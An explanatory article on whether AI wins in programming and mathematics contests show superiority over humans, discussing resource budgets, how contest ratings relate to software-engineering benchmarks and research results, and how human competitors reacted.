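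In the olympiad work by Ficek and colleagues, whether two models reached the gold-medal threshold depended on how many programs and how much feedback their developers allowed them. On the 2025 problems, the threshold was 438.3 points out of 600. The larger general-purpose model averaged 304 with one program per problem, and 502 with five rounds of up to 200 programs each and feedback on 50 submissions. The much smaller model went from 291 to 468.

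An equal time limit doesn't guarantee a fair comparison between AI systems and people. According to Google DeepMind (2025), Gemini followed the 2025 ICPC World Finals rules remotely and had the same five hours as the human teams. It solved eight problems in the first 45 minutes. Each human team had three people sharing one computer, so no team could have typed eight solutions at once.

Holding resources fixed is difficult because there is no natural way to equate an hour of a person's work with an hour of computing, so someone has to choose which resource to fix. If it is money, a system's measured skill rises whenever computing gets cheaper. ALE-Agent's winning run cost about $1,300, and the same run would look more skilful at half the price. If it is the number of drafts, a system that works by trying thousands of ideas is tested in a way nobody would use it.

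The two views suit different claims. Someone who wants to know who would win a contest, or what a customer can get by a deadline, should count the whole system with its full budget. The 2026 wins are good evidence for such claims. Someone who claims a system is more skilled than the best person under equal conditions has to name the resource held equal and report results at that level. Equal time and submission limits support the narrower claim that the system won under the contest's rules.

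### From contests to software work

After ALE-Agent's win, Sakana AI concluded that AI agents could match or exceed top human experts at complex tasks that need extended reasoning. This claim goes well beyond a result on one optimisation problem in four hours. Evidence for it has to come from the wider range of tasks it covers.

Contest ratings and software scores often rise together within one developer's line of models. From o1 to o3, the Codeforces rating of OpenAI's models rose from 1673 to 2724, and OpenAI reported a 22.8% improvement on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. DeepSeek's Flash model gained 182 rating points between versions 4 and 4.1, while its success rate on DeepSWE, which asks for new features in existing projects, rose from 54.4% to 74.2%. But developers improve many things between versions, so better contest skill may not have caused the other gains.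 A large rating gain can also come with a small gain in software scores. From o1-preview to o1, the rating rose by 415 points, but the pass rate on 65 project-style tasks from HackerRank rose by only about 3%.

Comparing models from different developers gives a less tidy picture. These figures come from *DeepSeek-V4*:

| Model | Codeforces rating | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-Bench Pro | GDPval-AA rating |
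|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3206 | 67.9% | 55.4% | 1554 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3168 | 75.1% | 57.7% | 1674 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3052 | 68.5% | 54.2% | 1314 |

Terminal-Bench tests command-line work, SWE-Bench Pro tests changes to real software, and GDPval-AA rates models on work-like tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has the highest Codeforces rating of the three models but doesn't lead on any of these other tests. But chance could easily account for its 38-point Codeforces lead over GPT-5.4, and three models are too few to establish a pattern.

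Larger comparisons have produced conflicting evidence on whether AI systems have one general ability. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75% of the variation. If that factor reflects a general ability, a model that is strong in contests should usually be strong elsewhere. But newer models tend to be better at everything, which by itself would produce a large common factor. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) adjusted for date and found three factors, with practical, work-like tasks on a separate factor from both hard reasoning and academic knowledge. On that analysis, a strong reasoning score is weaker evidence of ability at practical work than the single factor suggests.

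Studies of coding agents in use also find mismatches with benchmarks, but their samples are small. *AgentLens* (2026) compared reviews of 11 models' coding work with public benchmarks. Its quality score agreed best with another test of agents (a rank correlation of 0.82 over seven models) and correlated negatively with a test of instruction-following (−0.41). With 11 models, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.3, so the negative figure could be due to chance. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) found that benchmark gains matched users' ratings fairly well when one Claude model replaced another (a correlation of 0.66), but not when GPT-5 replaced Claude Sonnet 4 (−0.11). These correlations use at most seven benchmarks.

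A study of failures gives a better idea of what contests leave out. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) examined software tasks that an open model, Kimi K2.7 Code, had failed. The model omitted requirements, tested only the cases its program already handled, broke existing features, or checked its answer against an unverified assumption. The median failed run on DeepSWE still passed 86% of the tests for the new feature.

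Contest problems rarely test for these mistakes because their statements are short and complete, there is no older program to break, and a judge decides whether the answer is right. After Mehta and colleagues trained the model on 1,700 software tasks, its DeepSWE score rose from 31.0% to 43.4%, and it completed five of 20 projects that take hours to build, up from one. They conclude that the model mostly learned to finish its work, since it already had most of the technical knowledge. They didn't test it on contest problems, so the study can't show how much contest skill helps.

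Few of these studies include people. One exception, *Do AI Models Dream of Faster Code?* (2025), tested models on 65 tasks that involved speeding up code from real Java projects. The models did surprisingly well on some tasks, but their results were erratic and on average worse than the developers' own improvements. They had trouble finding which part of a program was slow, a step that contest problems never require. Current models are much stronger, so this result may be out of date.

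Some software tasks are still hard for recent systems. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), which tests the design of software specifications, the best agent scored 0.45 overall, with 0.70 on tasks from Linux and 0.21 on tasks from vLLM, a program for running language models. But low scores don't show that people would do better. To compare agents with software engineers, researchers would need to give engineers the same tasks, with comparable time and access to the project.

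### From contests to research

In mathematics, success in research followed success in contests within about two years. Po-Shen Loh coached the US olympiad team from 2013 to 2023. In the interview *四次带队夺得奥赛团体冠军，这位数学家如何看待AI冲击？* (刘, 2026), he recalled that AI systems reached silver-medal standard in 2024 on problems nobody had seen before. He took this as a sign that they could go beyond known approaches and would eventually succeed in research.

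An advanced version of Gemini Deep Think reached gold-medal standard in 2025. By February 2026, Deep Think was solving professional research problems under the direction of experts, according to Luong and Mirrokni's *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (2026). In October, OpenAI released a large set of research results. Tim Santens, a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), called them "almost unbelievable". Another, Roman Sauer, found one of his favourite techniques in the solutions to two very different problems and described both solutions as deeply creative. In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had found a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years.

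These results are much stronger evidence of research ability than any contest score. They fit Loh's prediction, but they came from newer models, so they don't show that the medal-winning systems could already do research. They also don't show that a contest rating measures research skill, since a model could gain 200 points by solving familiar kinds of problems faster. Several came from people and AI working together, so they are hard to use in a comparison between the two.

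### How competitors and organisers responded

The organisers of AtCoder's 2026 finals offered 600,000 yen to any contestant who finished first and beat the AI, but nobody won the prize. According to Understanding AI, they gave OpenAI two "humanity surrenders" awards, one for each division. Psyho, who had beaten OpenAI's model the year before, said the AI had "completely demolished" the human competitors in the heuristic contest.

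The Decoder reports that Psyho, commenting on the algorithm final, thought the AI had moved past either solving a problem quickly or being helpless. A system that can keep working on a hard problem is more reliable, because it is less likely to lose a contest after one bad start.

Understanding AI concluded that the finals were probably people's last realistic chance to win a programming contest against the top models, but added that human programmers weren't obsolete yet. The trend supports the prediction about contests, but whether programmers are obsolete depends on their work as a job, which the finals didn't test.

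Bradford, a high-school student who competes in olympiad mathematics, thinks the best AI is probably better than any individual at solving olympiad problems. Bradford had invented a problem and solved it in forty minutes, and GPT-6 found a cleaner solution in about three. But Bradford calls problem-solving a narrow part of olympiad mathematics, and has found that the models' skill at solving problems carries over poorly to writing good ones.
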